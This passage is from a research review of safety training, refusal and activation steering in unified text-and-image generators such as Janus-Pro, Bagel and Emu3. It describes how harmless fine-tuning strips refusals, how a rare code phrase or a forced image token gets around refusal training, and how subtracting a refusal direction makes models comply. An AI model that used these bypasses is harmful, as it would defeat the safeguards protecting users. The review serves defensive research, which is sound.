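Peng and colleagues also contrast Janus-Pro, which is both-safe on 63.5% of the text requests, with DeepSeek-VL-7B-Chat, a vision-language model that scores 97.8%. But Janus-Pro started from a base model, so it had little safety behaviour to lose. A fairer comparison in their results is with DeepSeek-VL-7B-Base, which comes from the same base model as Janus-Pro and can interpret pictures but not generate them. It is both-safe on 64.8% of the text requests, against 63.5% for Janus-Pro, and refuses 40.3%, against 39.8%. Both differences are within sampling error.

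Learning to generate images therefore did not visibly reduce Janus-Pro's safety on text requests. When a malicious question came with a harmless picture, Janus-Pro did worse than the other model, scoring 46.0% against 61.0%. The two models differed in training data as well as abilities, so image generation may not have caused this gap.

Ordinary fine-tuning is the main rival explanation for the models built on Qwen. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the backbone of Show-o2, Tar-7B and Bagel, on 100 examples from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. The examples contained no harmful requests, refusals or pictures. The attack success rate on a separate set of harmful requests rose from 7.27% to 63.60%, while the MMLU score fell only from 74.25% to 69.69%. With 100 examples from another harmless dataset, the attack success rate reached 73.60%.

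Guo and colleagues used different requests and a different judge, so their percentages aren't directly comparable with those from Uni-SafeBench. But their experiment shows that this backbone can lose most of its refusals without any image training. Converting it into a unified generator takes far more than 100 examples, and unless these include safety data, it will probably lose some refusals whether or not the examples contain images.

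The fine-tuning method also matters. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. When Guo and colleagues used it on the same 100 examples, the attack success rate was 4.50%, lower than before training. After 5,000 examples it was 9.09%, compared with 57.88% when they trained all the weights. However, *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that LoRA training on school maths problems substantially weakened safety in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, although less than training on harmful data did.

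Even the choice among harmless training examples can have a large effect on safety. Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026), in *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, fine-tuned Kimi-Audio, a language model that accepts speech, on parts of a dataset of harmless spoken questions. Before fine-tuning, the model gave harmful answers to 4.62% of harmful spoken requests. The rate was 5.38% after fine-tuning on a random quarter of the dataset and 87.12% after fine-tuning on the quarter closest in meaning to harmful requests. Differences in training data could therefore account for much of the spread between Show-o2, Tar-7B and Bagel, even if their developers never considered safety when choosing the data.

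Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct is evidence that a model can gain a new modality and still be safe. This vision-language model, which Peng and colleagues mark as safety-aligned, is both-safe on 98.7% of the malicious text requests. On malicious questions about harmless pictures, it scores 95.8%, compared with 75.6% for Tar-7B, 56.8% for Show-o2 and 38.5% for Bagel. However, it doesn't generate images, so it may have been easier to make safe.

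The work on fine-tuning also suggests what may have happened inside the unified models. Guo and colleagues tracked refusal and compliance signals through the layers of a model with extra safety training. After harmless fine-tuning, the refusal signal still rose through the middle and late layers, but a stronger compliance signal overrode it. Replacing the final layer's activation at the first answer position with its value from before fine-tuning restored 96.9% of the original refusal margin.

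After training on 100 harmless examples, 10 safety examples were enough to bring the attack success rate back to 0% in both model families tested. After 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples were enough. If unified models have lost their refusals in the same way, a similarly small number of text examples should restore them in written answers. If they need many more, image training has probably damaged refusals more than ordinary fine-tuning does.

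### Requests for pictures

None of the eight open unified models tested on image generation explicitly refused any of the 390 picture requests. This is unsurprising where the software forces the model into image mode. The scoring also has no label for a refusal, because the judge can mark a picture only as safe or unsafe. Bagel and Tar-7B also refused none of the 229 malicious edits.

Google's Gemini-2.5-flash-image, the only closed system tested on these tasks, refused 22.3% of the picture requests and 35.8% of the edit requests. Some of these refusals may come from filters outside the model, since it is a finished product. The refusals didn't give it a clear lead in safety, as it was both-safe on 66.9% of the picture requests, while the open models ranged from 58.2% for Tar-7B to 76.2% for JanusFlow. The judge rated 45.4% of its responses to malicious edit requests unsafe in context.

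If a model never refuses, its safe pictures may be failed attempts at harmful ones. JanusFlow was the least safe model on text requests, at 16.2%, and the safest on pictures. It also had the lowest score on a standard test of how well pictures match complex prompts. Across the eight open models, this score has a correlation of about −0.88 with the both-safe rate, so models that follow prompts better tend to be less safe. Tar-7B's edits fit the same explanation. They were both-safe 85.2% of the time, compared with 45.0% for Bagel, but Tar-7B scored 33.5 on a test of ordinary editing, compared with 69.4 for Bagel.

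Bagel was both-safe on 82.2% of the requests that threatened someone's privacy. Peng and colleagues suggest this may be because it can't draw recognisable individuals. On the 30 requests about self-harm, it was both-safe on only 20%.

Uni-SafeBench's results don't show that a safety-tuned backbone makes a generator's pictures less harmful. The five models that started from an instruction-tuned Qwen model were both-safe on an average of 65.7% of picture requests, compared with 71.1% for Emu3, Janus-Pro and JanusFlow, which had no safety-tuned backbone. But the groups also differ in drawing ability and much else, so these averages could hide a modest benefit from the backbone.

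### What a clean comparison would hold fixed

Roh and colleagues included a control that researchers could adapt to unified models. They fine-tuned the same audio models on written transcripts of the recordings, keeping the examples, the trained weights and the number of steps the same, so that only the modality of the training data changed.

For unified generators, researchers could train one copy of a safety-tuned backbone on harmless text alone, a second to interpret images, and a third to generate them. As far as possible, the copies should have the same captions, learning rate, number of steps and set of trainable weights. All three would then answer the same harmful and harmless text requests in the same chat format. Researchers could attribute a loss of safety to image-generation training only if the third copy became less safe than the other two by more than the normal variation between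 repeated training runs.

Image generation requires a different comparison because the backbone can't produce images. Researchers would need two generators built with the same recipe, one from a backbone with refusal training and one from a backbone without it. Two chat models trained on the same data, except for the refusal examples, would be better backbones than DeepSeek's base and chat versions, which are convenient but differ in more than safety. Researchers would first check that both generators depict harmless subjects equally well, then test them on harmful requests, in forced image mode and with the option of answering in words.

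## Experiments that train a unified model to refuse image requests

Meta tuned Chameleon, one of the first all-token models, for safety, but outsiders can't test how that affected the images the full model generates. Meta's *Releasing New AI Research Models to Accelerate Innovation at Scale* (2024) announced the release of "key components" of Chameleon under a research-only licence. According to Maginative's *Meta Releases New AI Models and Datasets for Open Research*, the released models accept text and images but output only text. Researchers can therefore check only whether Chameleon declines a drawing request in words.

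*OVERT* (2025), a benchmark of over-refusal in image generators, used Chameleon-7B's written refusals to select harmful prompts. It gave the model each candidate prompt eight times. To be kept, a prompt about illegal activities had to be refused all eight times, one about discrimination at least five times, and one about privacy, self-harm or sexual content at least once. *OVERT* set these thresholds partly to balance the benchmark, so they aren't refusal rates, but the differences between them may mean that Chameleon refused some kinds of harmful request much more reliably than others.

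Developers have a reason to avoid training unified models to refuse image requests. Peng and colleagues note that benchmarks of mixed text-and-image abilities may count a safety refusal as a failed task. In the most direct experiment on refusal, Aerni and colleagues retrained Janus-Pro to decline requests for one kind of picture.

### Drawing without describing

The experiment grew out of a problem that Aerni and colleagues call modal aphasia, in which a model can draw something accurately but can't describe it in words. They first tested ChatGPT, running GPT-5, on nine famous film posters. In separate conversations, it drew each poster from memory and described it in writing. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a list of requirements for each poster and graded the drawing and the description against it. The researchers repeated the grading three times and checked the results by hand.

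The descriptions failed about 45% of the requirements, compared with about 6% for the pictures. When describing one Harry Potter poster, ChatGPT gave Harry a wand instead of a sword and added Dumbledore, Snape and Draco Malfoy.

The grading inflated the gap somewhat. Whenever either version invented a character or object, the researchers added a requirement that it be absent, and only the descriptions invented any. In the grading run with published counts, the descriptions failed 20 of the 21 added requirements. Excluding those requirements, the descriptions still failed 43 of 122 (35%), while the pictures failed 6 (5%).

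Because OpenAI hasn't disclosed how GPT-5 generates images, Aerni and colleagues also ran controlled tests on Janus-Pro and Harmon. They trained only the language model backbone, so anything the system learned had to be stored there. In one test, the models learned to draw 600 invented people from their names, one for each combination of four eye colours, six hair colours, five hairstyles and five accessories. The portraits mostly had the right features, but when the models answered multiple-choice questions about the same people, their accuracy was about a third as high and barely better than guessing.

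In another test, made-up words stood for shapes, colours, patterns and positions. Janus-Pro put the shape in the right place in about 97% of its pictures, but when asked in words which position a term meant, it scored below the 25% expected from guessing. Both models also drew new combinations of the terms correctly, so they had learned more than a set of fixed images.

The training only went from a name to a picture, which may explain much of the result. Language models have a similar weakness within text, known as the reversal curse. After learning that A is B, a model often can't answer that B is A. Whatever the cause, a model can evidently link a phrase to a picture without linking the phrase to the ordinary words for what the picture shows. This is a problem for refusal training if a refusal depends on those words.

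### Two stages of training on Janus-Pro

Aerni and colleagues used only Janus-Pro for the refusal study, because Harmon's image mode always produces an image. Janus-Pro can answer a drawing request with either words or the start-of-image token when the software leaves that choice to the model. They used feet as a stand-in for a harmful subject.

In the first stage, the model learned to draw feet in response to "secondary balance units", a phrase with fewer than ten Google results. The phrase stood in for a code word used on an internet forum that the developer has never heard of. The training set had 50 photographs of feet, plus 32 ordinary images per photograph to preserve the model's general drawing ability.

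The second stage trained the model to refuse by pairing 110 requests for pictures of feet, some deliberately misspelled, with the reply "I cannot generate images of harmful content." It also paired 110 harmless requests with a short acceptance followed by the start-of-image token. This stage used no images and never included the rare phrase. The loss covered only the model's reply, so the model learned when to start an image but was not trained on what to draw.

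The researchers ran both stages three times with different random seeds. They then gave each model two requests that named feet and two that used the rare phrase, 512 times each, along with harmless requests from a standard benchmark. On average, the models refused 89% of the requests that named feet, 24% of those with the rare phrase, and none of the harmless ones.

The 24% is an average across three models. Two of them never refused the rare phrase, so the third must have refused it about 72% of the time. In every run, the model refused the rare phrase less often than the ordinary word. With 512 repetitions of each request, sampling error within a run is small, but three runs and two wordings are too few to estimate how often such a gap would occur. A developer who didn't know the phrase also couldn't tell whether a run had produced a model that usually refuses it or one that never does.

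Aerni and colleagues then bypassed the choice by inserting the start-of-image token themselves, as Janus-Pro's standard software does. The models still drew recognisable feet, and refusal training had not reduced this ability or damaged drawing in general. The retrained models scored 0.732 on a benchmark of how well pictures match their prompts, compared with 0.738 for the original Janus-Pro.

This fits the prediction that refusal training mainly affects the choice of words. However, the forced-image test left out the system prompt that accompanied every refusal example. With that prompt, the activations might have been closer to those that precede a refusal, and they might have affected the picture somewhat. The test clearly shows that the ability remained, but it is weaker evidence about what the model would draw in the setting where it had learned to refuse.

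### Different modality or unfamiliar wording

Aerni and colleagues conclude that the refusals applied mainly in text and left the concept accessible in images. But the 89% refusal rate is evidence of partial transfer. A few hundred written examples were enough to control whether the model drew anything, if the request resembled those in training. So ordinary refusal training can be reused for image requests when the model is free to answer in text.

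The low rate for the rare phrase is harder to interpret because that phrase differed from "feet" in two ways, either of which could have caused the drop. It was missing from the refusal examples, and the models had learned its meaning only through pictures.

A text-only model might also fail to refuse a request that uses an unfamiliar synonym. For example, a language model trained to decline stories about feet will probably comply when asked for a story about "secondary balance units" if the phrase is new to it, but the story won't be about feet. Janus-Pro's failure mattered because the model could still draw the subject it had failed to refuse.

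A fair comparison would therefore need a text-only model that recognises the phrase. Even that might not be enough, because Xu, Wang and Zhu (2026) found in *Question, Then Affirm* that rewording a statement can make an open language model refuse it less often, even though the model still recognises it as harmful.

Teaching the same phrase in two ways would distinguish between the explanations. One copy of Janus-Pro would learn it from captioned photographs, as in the original study. Another would learn it from sentences in which it plainly means feet, with the same number of examples and training steps. Both copies would then receive the same 220 refusal examples and the same requests for pictures. If both failed to refuse the rare phrase, unfamiliar wording would be enough to explain the failure. If only the copy trained on photographs failed, the modality would matter. The original three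 runs gave rates of 0%, 0% and about 72%, so such a study would need far more than three runs per copy.

Two quicker checks would also help. Before training the models to refuse, researchers could ask them what the phrase means, to see whether they can explain it. Researchers could also test a familiar synonym that isn't among the refusal examples. "Tootsies" might qualify, since the backbone's ordinary training text probably included it. If a model refused to draw "tootsies" but drew "secondary balance units", it would have generalised by meaning, but only to words it understood from text.

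The choice of feet also limits what the result shows. Feet aren't a harmful subject, so Janus-Pro had to learn an arbitrary rule from 110 examples. Training on a subject that a model already associates with harm might generalise better. Shi and colleagues trained a version of Bagel to decline impossible edits, and it did learn a fairly general rule, since impossibility isn't tied to a particular word.

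### Preferences between pictures

To influence what a picture contains, developers need a loss that covers the image tokens. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Emu3's developers used to improve image quality, is one option. Each example consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred output $y_w$ and a rejected output $y_l$, and the loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

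Here $\pi$ is the probability of an output under the model being trained, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is its probability under a frozen copy of the original. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from the original.

The two models are identical at the start of training, so the bracket is zero and the loss is $\ln 2$, or about 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the preferred output and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to about 0.626 when $\beta$ is 0.1. A loss that stays near 0.693 means the model has hardly learned to favour the preferred outputs.

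Rao and Rachuri (2026), in *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?*, applied DPO to the 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Janus-Pro, but didn't test safety preferences. For understanding, they used 1,300 pairs of answers to questions about photographs and preferred the answer that covered more of what the photograph showed. For generation, they used 288 pairs, each with a real photograph and the model's own picture for the same caption, and preferred the photograph. They trained the image head and low-rank weights added to the backbone for 1,000 steps, and ran each condition with three seeds.

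| Training | Answers, 7B | Pictures, 7B | Answers, 1B | Pictures, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.490 | 26.9 | 2.565 | 25.1 |
| Answers only | 2.753 | 26.8 | 2.945 | 24.9 |
| Pictures only | 2.498 | 26.7 | 2.556 | 24.1 |
| Both, equal weights | 2.485 | 26.9 | 2.713 | 24.6 |
| Both, 93% weight on answers | 2.523 | 26.7 | 2.725 | 24.4 |

*Results from Rao and Rachuri. Answers score from 0 to 6. Picture scores are CLIPScores, an automatic measure of how well a picture matches its prompt. Higher is better for both.*

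Training on answers improved answers, although Rao and Rachuri attribute 42% of the larger model's gain to longer responses. Training on pictures made no measurable difference to the larger model's pictures, and the loss for pictures ended at 0.691, almost exactly where it began. The same training made the smaller model's pictures worse.

To see how the two tasks interfere, the researchers compared their gradients, which are the changes to the shared weights that would reduce each loss. In the larger model, the average cosine similarity between the two gradients was −0.0001, so they neither reinforced nor opposed each other. But the gradient for pictures was about 14 times as large as the one for answers, mainly because the loss for a picture adds up 576 image tokens, while an answer has only 30 to 100 text tokens. When the two losses were weighted equally, the picture task dominated training,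 and the larger model's gain in answers disappeared. Putting 93% of the weight on answers avoided a decline, but the remaining improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

This could be a problem for safety training that mixes written refusals with preferences between pictures. Aerni and colleagues used a refusal of only seven words, so the imbalance would probably be even greater unless developers corrected for it.

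Rao and Rachuri suspect that DPO struggles with image tokens because it adds up their probabilities one at a time, while the quality of a picture depends on all 576 tokens together. In their experiments, training on pictures barely moved the model from its original behaviour. Training on answers moved it far, so the added weights had enough capacity to learn. If they are right, DPO may also struggle with harmful content, which depends on the arrangement of many tokens too.

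Other results cast doubt on such a general obstacle. Emu3 also generates image tokens, and human judges rated its pictures higher after DPO, though its scores on several automatic benchmarks did not improve. Rao and Rachuri relied on automatic scores and had at most 288 picture pairs. The survey *Integrating Reinforcement Learning with Visual Generative Models* (2025) lists two more uses of DPO on models that generate images token by token, as well as DUO, a method that uses preferences to suppress unsafe images. A model may also distinguish harmful pictures from harmless ones more easily than real photographs from good imitations, but results from pairs chosen for quality can't establish this.

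### Redirecting the picture

A model can also answer a harmful request with a harmless picture. *Safe Autoregressive Image Generation with Iterative Self-Improving Codebooks* (2026) presents a method that uses a unified model's image understanding to correct its image generator. The model generates pictures from a set of prompts and judges which are harmful. For each harmful picture, it replaces the unsafe words in the prompt with safe ones and generates a new picture.

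The method then looks up the codebook vectors for the tokens in each pair of pictures and averages the differences:

$$E = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(F_i^{\text{harmful}} - F_i^{\text{safe}}\right)$$

Here $F_i$ contains one vector for each position in picture $i$. Backgrounds and other features common to both pictures should mostly cancel, much as shared features do when calculating a refusal direction. The main directions in $E$ define a "harmful space", and the method removes the part of each codebook entry that lies in that space. If the harmful direction were the first of two coordinates, an entry of (3, 2) would become (0, 2) at full strength.

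Removing these components also makes ordinary pictures worse, so a second step fine-tunes the codebook on safe images while blocking any change in the harmful directions. On harmless prompts, a score for how closely pictures match the text fell from 0.793 to 0.752 after the removal and recovered to 0.789 after fine-tuning. The researchers repeat the cycle until safety stops improving, usually after about three rounds.

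| Model | Sexual | Violence | Self-harm | Shocking | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro 7B | 9% → 5% | 32% → 18% | 36% → 19% | 47% → 28% | 67.9 → 68.3 |
| Emu3 | 13% → 5% | 38% → 22% | 38% → 22% | 49% → 30% | 66.4 → 68.1 |
| VILA-U | 11% → 3% | 34% → 16% | 41% → 20% | 51% → 31% | 69.7 → 69.9 |

*Share of pictures that classifiers flagged as harmful before and after the codebook edit, on prompts from I2P, a collection of 4,703 prompts used to test for inappropriate images.*

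Across these models and categories, the rates fell by 39% to 73%, with little change in image quality. However, a large share of the pictures for some categories remained harmful, and classifier errors affect the before-and-after figures. The method also depends on the model's judgement of its own pictures, so kinds of harm it fails to recognise may never enter the harmful space.

The edit changes neither the transformer's weights nor its written answers, and it overlaps with concept erasure because it removes part of the ability to draw the subject. Still, the self-judging step succeeded, which shows that these models could recognise harm in pictures they had just drawn. This ability didn't limit what they drew until a separate procedure connected it to image generation.

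Researchers have also used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better outputs, to redirect image generators away from unsafe images. *SafeDiffusion-R1* (2026) steers unsafe prompts towards safe alternatives while training diffusion models, and *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) monitors a picture as it forms. Both approaches give the user a picture instead of an explanation. That may suit a request that accidentally leads to nudity, but it could confuse someone whose harmless request was misinterpreted.

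### Reasoning before drawing

Some unified models can write a plan before they generate an image. *Unsafe by Reciprocity* (2026) found that adding the developers' standard planning prompt consistently lowered the attack success rate for images. The plans tended to describe the scene in more neutral terms than the original request, which partly explains the drop. Because the prompt contained no special safety instructions, some of the language backbone's tendency to avoid harmful content may be carrying over to the image through the written plan. This protection is fragile, since the same study found that a model's ability to rewrite prompts can also make its images more harmful.

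Written reasoning also doesn't guarantee that a model will examine the request, as Shi and colleagues found with impossible edits, but training could make this check explicit. *SafeGRPO* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train an assistant that answers questions about images. Before answering, the assistant describes the image, then labels the image, the written request and the combination of the two as safe or unsafe. The third label is needed for cases where the image and request are harmless separately but unsafe together. A unified generator could make the same checks before deciding whether to refuse or produce the start-of-image token.

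Developers already use reinforcement learning on both the plans and the pictures that unified models produce, mostly to improve quality. *Learning Native Reflection in Unified Models with Interleaved Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes earlier methods that reward a written plan together with the one picture made from it. In its own method, UMM-Reflection, the model then inspects that first picture, writes down what is wrong, and either draws a revised version or stops. The model learns from pictures it makes during training, which avoids the fixed pairs that Rao and Rachuri identified as a weakness of DPO.

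Rewarding safety in such a loop would let a model catch harm that wasn't apparent from the request. *Iterative Prompt Refinement for Safer Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) uses a separate multimodal model for a similar check. That model looks at the prompt and the finished image, and rewrites the prompt only if the image is unsafe. Such a check might have caught the feet that Janus-Pro drew for "secondary balance units", because it would depend on recognising feet in the picture, not on knowing the phrase.

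## Experiments that steer a generator's internal activations

Steering needs only a vector and access to a model's activations, so researchers can quickly try it on a new generator. The best-known example in safety is the refusal direction in language models. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that adding this direction made chat models refuse harmless requests and subtracting it made them comply with harmful ones. Work from 2026 explains much of how this direction works.

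In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) traced the effect of steering through three small chat models. They computed the steering direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, added it at one layer, and measured which connections in the later layers carried the change. About 8% to 11% of those connections were enough to reproduce 85% of the effect on the model's choice of words. A random set twice as large reproduced less than 10% of the effect.

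In attention, queries and keys determine which earlier tokens a position draws on, and values determine what it copies from them. When Cheng and colleagues froze the queries and keys at their unsteered settings, steering lost only 8.83% of its effectiveness. The most important connections led to the values, the feed-forward layers and the output layer that scores words. The refusal direction therefore mostly changes what later tokens copy rather than which tokens they copy from.

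Image tokens also copy information from the prompt through attention, so part of this route should exist when a unified generator produces an image. But Janus-Pro relies on a separate image head, so its image loop does not use the route to the word scores.

### Triggering a refusal or changing the content

Researchers use similar arithmetic to find the refusal direction, which changes how a model responds, and a content direction, which changes what a scene contains when added. The content direction comes from comparing a harmful and a harmless description of almost the same scene.

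Steering along a content direction has an obvious meaning in an image. For example, it can replace a wounded man with a sleeping one. It is not obvious what a refusal direction should do, because no image naturally means "I can't help with that".

The sign of the steering direction also matters. Adding a refusal direction makes activations resemble those produced by a harmful prompt, which triggers a refusal in text. In forced image mode, where the model can't refuse, it might make the picture more harmful. A content direction for safety points the other way, from harmful to harmless.

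### Refusal directions and pictures that users supply

In *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) tested whether a refusal direction found with text alone works when the harm is in a picture. The models they tested can read images and video but only produce text. They computed the direction from harmful and harmless written prompts, then asked the models to caption harmful and harmless pictures and counted the replies that contained standard refusal phrases.

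Steering with the text direction made Gemma 3, Qwen3-VL and InternVL 3.5 refuse more harmful pictures. At most layers, the models refused harmful pictures more often than harmless ones, but stronger steering made them refuse harmless pictures too. When steered at one layer, Gemma 3 declined to caption 96.4% of the harmless pictures.

The cause was an offset between text and images, which moved the activations for any picture, harmful or not, towards the refusal side. To estimate this offset, D'Incà and colleagues averaged the model's activations on randomly coloured images with no content. They then subtracted this average from the activations for every later input. Suppose that harmful pictures score 5 along the refusal direction, harmless ones 4 and the randomly coloured images 4.5. Harmful and harmless pictures both fall on the refusal side until the correction subtracts 4.5, which leaves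 harmful pictures at 0.5 and harmless ones at −0.5.

The full method, MARS, steers only inputs whose corrected score is positive. It also picks one layer to steer and limits how far each activation can move.

| Model | Unsteered | MARS without centring | Full MARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 18.2% / 0.1% | 26.4% / 4.0% | 43.3% / 1.3% |
| InternVL 3.5 | 11.2% / 0.5% | 72.8% / 63.9% | 70.4% / 10.3% |
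| Molmo2 | 0.2% / 0.1% | 97.1% / 99.2% | 68.1% / 7.3% |

*Share of harmful / harmless pictures that each model refused to caption, from D'Incà and colleagues.*

Molmo2 refused nearly everything without centring, but with centring it refused about two thirds of the harmful pictures and 7.3% of the harmless ones. Qwen3-VL's refusals of harmful pictures rose from 14.2% to 78.5%, while it refused only 2.2% of harmless ones.

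Accuracy on MMMU, a test of university-level questions with images, barely changed for four of the five models tested. The fifth, Qwen3.5, fell from 50.8% to 38.2%, losing about a quarter of its correct answers, though D'Incà and colleagues describe this as modest over-refusal.

The direction also worked on video inputs, but its effect varied by model. When harmful videos came with harmless-sounding questions, Qwen3-VL's refusal rate rose from 28.8% to 88.2%, while InternVL 3.5's rose only from 4.7% to 11.9%.

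This is good evidence of a cross-modal effect on inputs, since the researchers used no harmful images or videos to find the direction. In a unified generator, the same approach might help the model decline to edit a harmful photograph when it can answer in text. The result doesn't show how the direction would affect an image the model is generating.

### Moving a content direction into an image generator

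Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026), in *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, took a content direction from a language model and used it to steer separate image and video generators. They started with 1,000 pairs of prompts. In one pair, a man lies still on a city sidewalk at night, and in the harmful version a bloodied corpse lies there instead. For each prompt, they averaged the language model's last-layer activations over all the tokens. They then averaged the differences between the safe and unsafe versions:

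$$v_s = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_s(x_i^{\text{safe}}) - h_s(x_i^{\text{unsafe}})\right)$$

Here $h_s(x)$ is the average activation for prompt $x$. This vector would be meaningless in another model, whose activations have different coordinates and often a different number of them. So Poppi and colleagues ran 27,000 texts, all of them harmless, through both the language model and the generator's text encoder, and fitted a map $T$ from one set of activations to the other.

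The map can stretch or shrink a vector, so they used it only for direction and set the length separately:

$$v_t = \beta\,\lVert v_s\rVert\,\frac{T(v_s)}{\lVert T(v_s)\rVert}, \qquad \hat{h} = h + \alpha\,v_t$$

The factor $\beta$ is the typical length of harmless activations in the generator's encoder divided by their typical length in the language model, after subtracting each model's average. The strength $\alpha$ sets how far to push every token of the prompt.

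Take a made-up example with two components, in which two pairs of prompts give differences of (−2, 1) and (−2, −1). Their average is (−2, 0), which has length 2. In the harmless texts, the generator's coordinates are rotated by 90 degrees from the language model's, so the map turns (−2, 0) into (0, −2). If harmless activations typically have length 10 in the language model and 5 in the generator's encoder, $\beta$ is 0.5 and the new vector should have length 1, which gives (0, −1). At a strength of 3, a prompt activation of (4, 5) becomes (4, 2), so only the component linked to harm shrinks.

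Poppi and colleagues tried three language models as sources and three kinds of map. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B with a map limited to rotation and with ridge regression, a linear map that can also stretch. For comparison, they also tried a random vector and a direction measured from harmful prompts in the generator's own encoder.

| Vector | Flux1-Schnell | Flux1-Dev | Qwen-Image | Z-Image-Turbo |
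|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7% / 0.319 / 29.2 | 28.6% / 0.309 / 34.5 | 38.4% / 0.332 / 31.5 | 30.4% / 0.319 / 31.7 |
| Generator's own | 8.5% / 0.306 / 35.3 | 9.6% / 0.296 / 43.5 | 16.3% / 0.318 / 34.6 | 9.1% / 0.288 / 42.1 |
| Llama, rotation | 3.8% / 0.308 / 34.4 | 3.5% / 0.284 / 49.1 | 8.7% / 0.297 / 43.1 | 0.2% / 0.249 / 73.5 |
| Llama, ridge | 11.0% / 0.306 / 35.5 | 12.4% / 0.297 / 42.4 | 17.1% / 0.319 / 33.9 | 10.5% / 0.287 / 42.2 |
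| Random | 28.1% / 0.313 / 31.8 | 29.9% / 0.306 / 36.6 | 22.2% / 0.279 / 42.1 | 17.1% / 0.274 / 45.8 |

*Attack success rate on I2P prompts / CLIP score on harmless captions / FID, from Poppi and colleagues. Higher CLIP scores and lower FIDs are better.*

The two Flux models provide the clearest evidence. Llama's direction cut their attack success rates by more than half with either map, while a random vector hardly changed them. On 1,000 prompts from MMA-Diffusion, a set of attacks on image generators, Llama's direction with the rotation map lowered Flux1-Dev's rate from 21.1% to 2.0%, compared with 21.8% for the random vector.

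The results for Qwen-Image and Z-Image-Turbo are harder to interpret, because steering with a random vector also made their pictures less harmful. Steering in any direction can damage a picture so much that a classifier detects nothing harmful in it. Such damage probably contributed to Z-Image-Turbo's rate of 0.2%, since its FID more than doubled. The evidence for ridge regression is stronger on Qwen-Image, where it lowered the attack success rate further than the random vector did and damaged harmless pictures less.

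Using a separate direction for each kind of harm gave a better balance between safety and quality when the researchers told the system which kind each prompt involved. Directions from larger language models weren't better overall. Those from larger Llama and Mistral models preserved image quality better but left more harmful pictures, and using a larger Qwen model made almost no difference.

In all these systems, Poppi and colleagues added the vector to the text encoder's activations, and a separate diffusion network then generated the image from the encoder's altered output. The results show that a content direction can transfer from one text-reading model to another, but not that image tokens respond to it. None of these systems is a unified generator in the strict sense.

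### Video generators

Poppi and colleagues applied the same procedure to Wan2.2, a video diffusion model. They used 286 prompts about pornography, violence, gore, disturbing content and illegal activities, and checked four frames of each video with two image classifiers. With Llama's direction and the rotation map, the attack success rate fell from about 75% at a strength of −3 to about 7% at a strength of 5.

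This range overstates the benefit, because a strength of −3 pushes the model towards harmful content. The proper baseline is the unsteered model, at a strength of zero. The CLIP score stayed fairly stable and was highest at strengths between 1 and 3, but the researchers report no FID for video. Harm that appears briefly or depends on movement may also not show up in four frames.

As with images, the vector changed only the prompt's representation. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) describes vectors that act on both the image and text tokens of diffusion models, including a 5-billion-parameter version of Wan2.2. It uses different vectors for early and late denoising steps because the early steps set the layout and the late ones refine detail. The paper is about reinforcement learning, so it is evidence that constant vectors can influence these models,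 but it is not evidence that they make video safer.

Poppi and colleagues also cite a 2026 method that extracts a "refusal vector" for a video generator from paired data and uses it to edit the same model. A video generator doesn't write refusals, so such a vector has to work by changing the content of the video.

### Steering the network that draws

Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) steered both the text encoder and the image network. They tested the diffusion model Z-Image and the autoregressive model Infinity, which predicts the bits of each image token. Because it is autoregressive, Infinity is closer to Janus-Pro or Emu3 than the other image generators discussed so far are, although it has a separate text encoder and only generates images.

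They built a set of 2,300 matched pairs of safe and unsafe prompts, from which Poppi and colleagues later took their 1,000 pairs. One pair describes a spiderweb tattoo with and without a swastika in the centre. Their method, Conditioned Activation Transport, replaces the fixed vector with a small neural network:

$$z' = z + \alpha\,C(\bar z)\,\bigl(T(\bar z) - \bar z\bigr)$$

Here $z$ is a token's activation and $\bar z$ is the average over all tokens at that layer. The network $T$ predicts what the average would be for a safe version of the picture, and every token's activation shifts by the same amount. The gate $C$ is 1 if $\bar z$ falls in the region where harmful examples lie, and 0 otherwise. Training also penalises $T$ for changing activations that were already safe. The gate plays much the same role as the positive-score rule in MARS, but it prevents damage to harmless pictures rather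 than unnecessary refusals.

On Infinity, the method reduced the attack success rate from 31.7% to 4.8%, while the CLIP score on harmless captions fell from 0.33 to 0.32. A fixed vector reduced the rate to 12.2% with the same CLIP score. On Z-Image, the method reduced the rate from 33.9% to 7.0%, and a fixed vector reduced it to 9.6%.

The test set had only 230 prompts, so the gap on Z-Image amounts to six pictures and could easily be chance. The gap on Infinity is 17 pictures, which is less likely to be chance, though these results are the best of many settings for each method. Chrabąszcz and colleagues conclude that safety in image generators is too complex for a single linear direction. Their results support fixed vectors more than that conclusion suggests, since even on the autoregressive model a fixed vector prevented more than half of the harmful pictures with few drawbacks.

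The attack success rate isn't enough by itself to judge a steering method. Another linear method eliminated harmful pictures from Infinity, but the CLIP score fell to 0.07, which means the pictures no longer had much to do with their captions.

| Part steered | Z-Image | Infinity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.9% | 31.7% |
| Text encoder only | 2.2% | 30.4% |
| Image network only | 35.7% | 33.0% |
| Both | 7.0% | 4.8% |

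*Attack success rates from Chrabąszcz and colleagues.*

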